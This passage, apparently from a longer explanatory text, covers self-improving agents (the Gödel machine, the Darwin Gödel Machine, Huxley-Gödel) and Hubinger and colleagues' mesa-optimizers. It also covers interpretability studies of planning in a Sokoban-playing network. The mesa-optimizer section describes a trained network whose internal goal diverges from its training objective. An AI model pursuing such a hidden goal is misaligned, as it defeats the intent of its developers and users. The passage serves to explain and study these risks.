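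Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two products based on this research. Fugu picks one worker for each input. It bases this choice on its internal activity, without writing any text, so it adds little delay. Fugu-Ultra combines several workers and takes longer. Sakana AI reports that the two outperform publicly available models on many benchmarks, but it tested its own products itself and took the other models' scores from their developers.

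### Rewriting code after a proof

Training a controller and using it are separate stages, but an agent that rewrites its own code can alternate between building itself and solving problems. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described an idealized agent of this kind, the Gödel machine. According to *Gödel Machines*, the machine can change any part of its code once it has proved that the change is useful.

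The machine starts with a program for its tasks and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and the utility it should maximize. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it satisfies this condition:

> expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search

Suppose the machine has 1,000 problems left and takes 10 seconds on each. It finds new code that takes 8 seconds per problem and 100 seconds to install. Switching would reduce the remaining time from 10,000 seconds to 8,100, but the new code has no proof searcher, so the machine could never improve itself again. If another minute of searching would find code that takes 5 seconds per problem and also takes 100 seconds to install, waiting would reduce the total to 5,160 seconds. The machine therefore can't prove that it should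 switch now, so it continues searching.

This is a choice between acting and computing further, as in metareasoning. The rewrite also builds a solver for later problems. The machine's utility covers everything it will do, so the proof doesn't need to treat the current problem separately.

Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal because the machine must first prove that looking for an alternative would not be better. His overview *2006* (2007) extends this claim to rewrites that remove the proof searcher. But if the axioms describe the environment incorrectly, a valid proof can still lead to a bad rewrite.

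The condition also excludes any improvement that the machine can't prove. A programmer may have good evidence that a new prompt helps a language model fix bugs, but nobody has axioms about language models and software that would prove it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible implementation of the Gödel machine as elusive until capable language-model agents appeared, and those agents use tests instead of proofs.

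### Rewriting code after a test

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents a coding agent that modifies its own code and keeps an archive of the resulting versions. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from the archive as a parent.
2. The parent edits a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. It adds the new agent to the archive if it still works as a coding agent, and otherwise discards it.

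The system doesn't always build on the best agent so far, because a weaker one may contain an idea that becomes useful after further changes. During the search, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

A test is much easier to run than a proof is to find, but it can mislead. Suppose 20 rewrites have no effect, and every resulting agent has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 60 tasks. The best of the 20 will still score about 62 percent on average. Luck is unlikely to explain a gain of 30 points, but it can easily make a useless change look like a modest improvement.

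In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stay fixed, and its developers leave changing them to future work. The agents can therefore become better at editing code, but they can't change the meta level of the search, which is how the search selects the next agent to edit.

Later systems relax this restriction or change what guides the search. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure for an agent's clade (the agent and its descendants). An agent with a mediocre score can then be a good parent if its descendants do well.

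When the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites an agent, the change helps with later tasks. Editing an agent is also a programming task, so a better coding agent may be better at producing the next version. Live-SWE-Agent, also described in the survey, changes its own tools while working on a software problem. Suppose it is looking for a bug and writes a script that searches the code more precisely than its existing tool. Deciding to write the script is metareasoning, because the agent spends time on it to make the rest of the search easier. If it keeps the script for later bugs, it has also done some of a builder's work.

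### Optimizers that training produces

A builder may also produce a solver that plans without anyone having programmed it to. Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system.

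The training process is the base optimizer, and its goal is the base objective. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a **mesa-optimizer** and its goal the mesa-objective. They use "mesa" as an opposite of "meta".

The two objectives can differ. Suppose a developer trains a network to reach the exit of a maze, and every exit in the training mazes is green. The network might learn to search for a route to the exit or to the nearest green object. Both goals produce the same moves during training, so they receive the same scores. In a new maze with a gray exit and a green plant, a network with the second goal would plan an efficient route to the plant.

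A base optimizer builds a mesa-optimizer, which then solves the task. Training does its computation before deployment, using scores from past mazes to choose the network's parameters. Unlike a meta level, it doesn't choose what the network should compute next in a new maze.

This difference helps explain why a trained network's goal can differ from its training objective. In Russell and Wefald's scheme, the value of a computation comes from the utility of the action it might improve. The meta level may estimate that value badly, but it has no separate goal. Training passes on its objective only indirectly, by favoring networks whose behavior scores well, and networks with different internal goals may behave the same way.

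A mesa-optimizer could have a meta level of its own if it also decided how long to search. Researchers have found roughly this behavior in a network that plays Sokoban.

### A network that walks in circles

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push may make the level impossible to finish. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network with 1.29 million parameters that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in search procedure.

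The network does a fixed amount of computation before each move but carries information from one move to the next. Showing it the same picture for several steps at the start, while its moves have no effect, gives it more time to compute. Six of these "thinking steps" raised its success rate by 4.7 percent.

In ordinary play, the network can get more time to compute only by moving. It sometimes walks in a loop and returns to where it started without touching a box. Each move lowers the reward by 0.1 points, and finishing a level adds 10, so a four-move loop lowers the reward by 0.4. The loop is worthwhile if the extra computation raises the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points, ignoring the smaller rewards for placing boxes.

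Taufeeque and colleagues used probes, simple formulas fitted to the network's internal activity, to predict which way each box would move. The probes could predict pushes about 50 moves ahead. When the researchers changed the activity that the probes used, the network often changed its moves to match, so the activity seems to represent a plan the network uses.

Several findings suggest that the loops give the network time to improve this plan:

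- Most loops begin in the first five moves of a level, when the plan is least complete.
- The predictions scored 51 percent at the start of a loop, compared with 68 percent at similar times outside loops. They then improved about 60 percent faster during the loops.
- Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early loops.
- When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the network followed the same path for at least the next 30 moves in at least 60 percent of levels.

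Taufeeque and colleagues also trained new versions of the network that could stand still. As they reduced the penalty for standing still, the network did it more often, but the total time it spent looping or standing still stayed about the same. This is hard to explain if the loops are only mistakes, although the researchers think a small fraction of them are accidental.

The choice between walking in a loop and pushing a box has the effect of a meta-level decision, but the experiments don't show that the network estimates how much another step of thinking would help. It may have learned only that moving away from the boxes tends to lead to higher rewards when its plan is in a certain condition. In that case, training gave the network a habit of taking extra time when it is useful, as it gave De Sabbata and colleagues' models a habit of adjusting the length of their reasoning.

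### Does the network search?

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one. They defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, predicting how well each would turn out and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this. They found no internal estimate of how good each plan was, and the number of thinking steps the network needed for a level didn't match the amount of work needed by A*, a standard search algorithm. They acknowledged that the network might search in a way their tests couldn't detect.

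Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They also found that changing its internal plans changed its behavior, but they thought its method strongly resembled a search that works in parallel from both ends of a route.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the network's parts to find out how it builds a plan:

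1. It starts short paths at the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends the paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. When a path reaches an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can replace them.
4. Where paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The plan is stored in 59 of the network's 96 channels, or groups of internal values. When the researchers erased the information carried over in those 59 channels, the success rate fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing it in the other 37 reduced the rate by 10.5 percent, while erasing it in a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3 percent. They found similar channels in four other networks they had trained separately.

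These results make the network look more like a searcher than the 2024 study suggested, because it develops competing paths and abandons some of them. But a path's strength may not measure how good its outcome would be. The network could be following learned rules about which paths to extend, without predicting and comparing results, which would be planning without search by the strict definition.

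The same uncertainty makes it unclear whether the network is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an objective inside the system, and finding a plan doesn't establish that the network has such an objective. If researchers found one, they could change it and check whether the network's plans changed to match. Taufeeque and colleagues released their network partly so that others could use it to study how to identify a model's goals.
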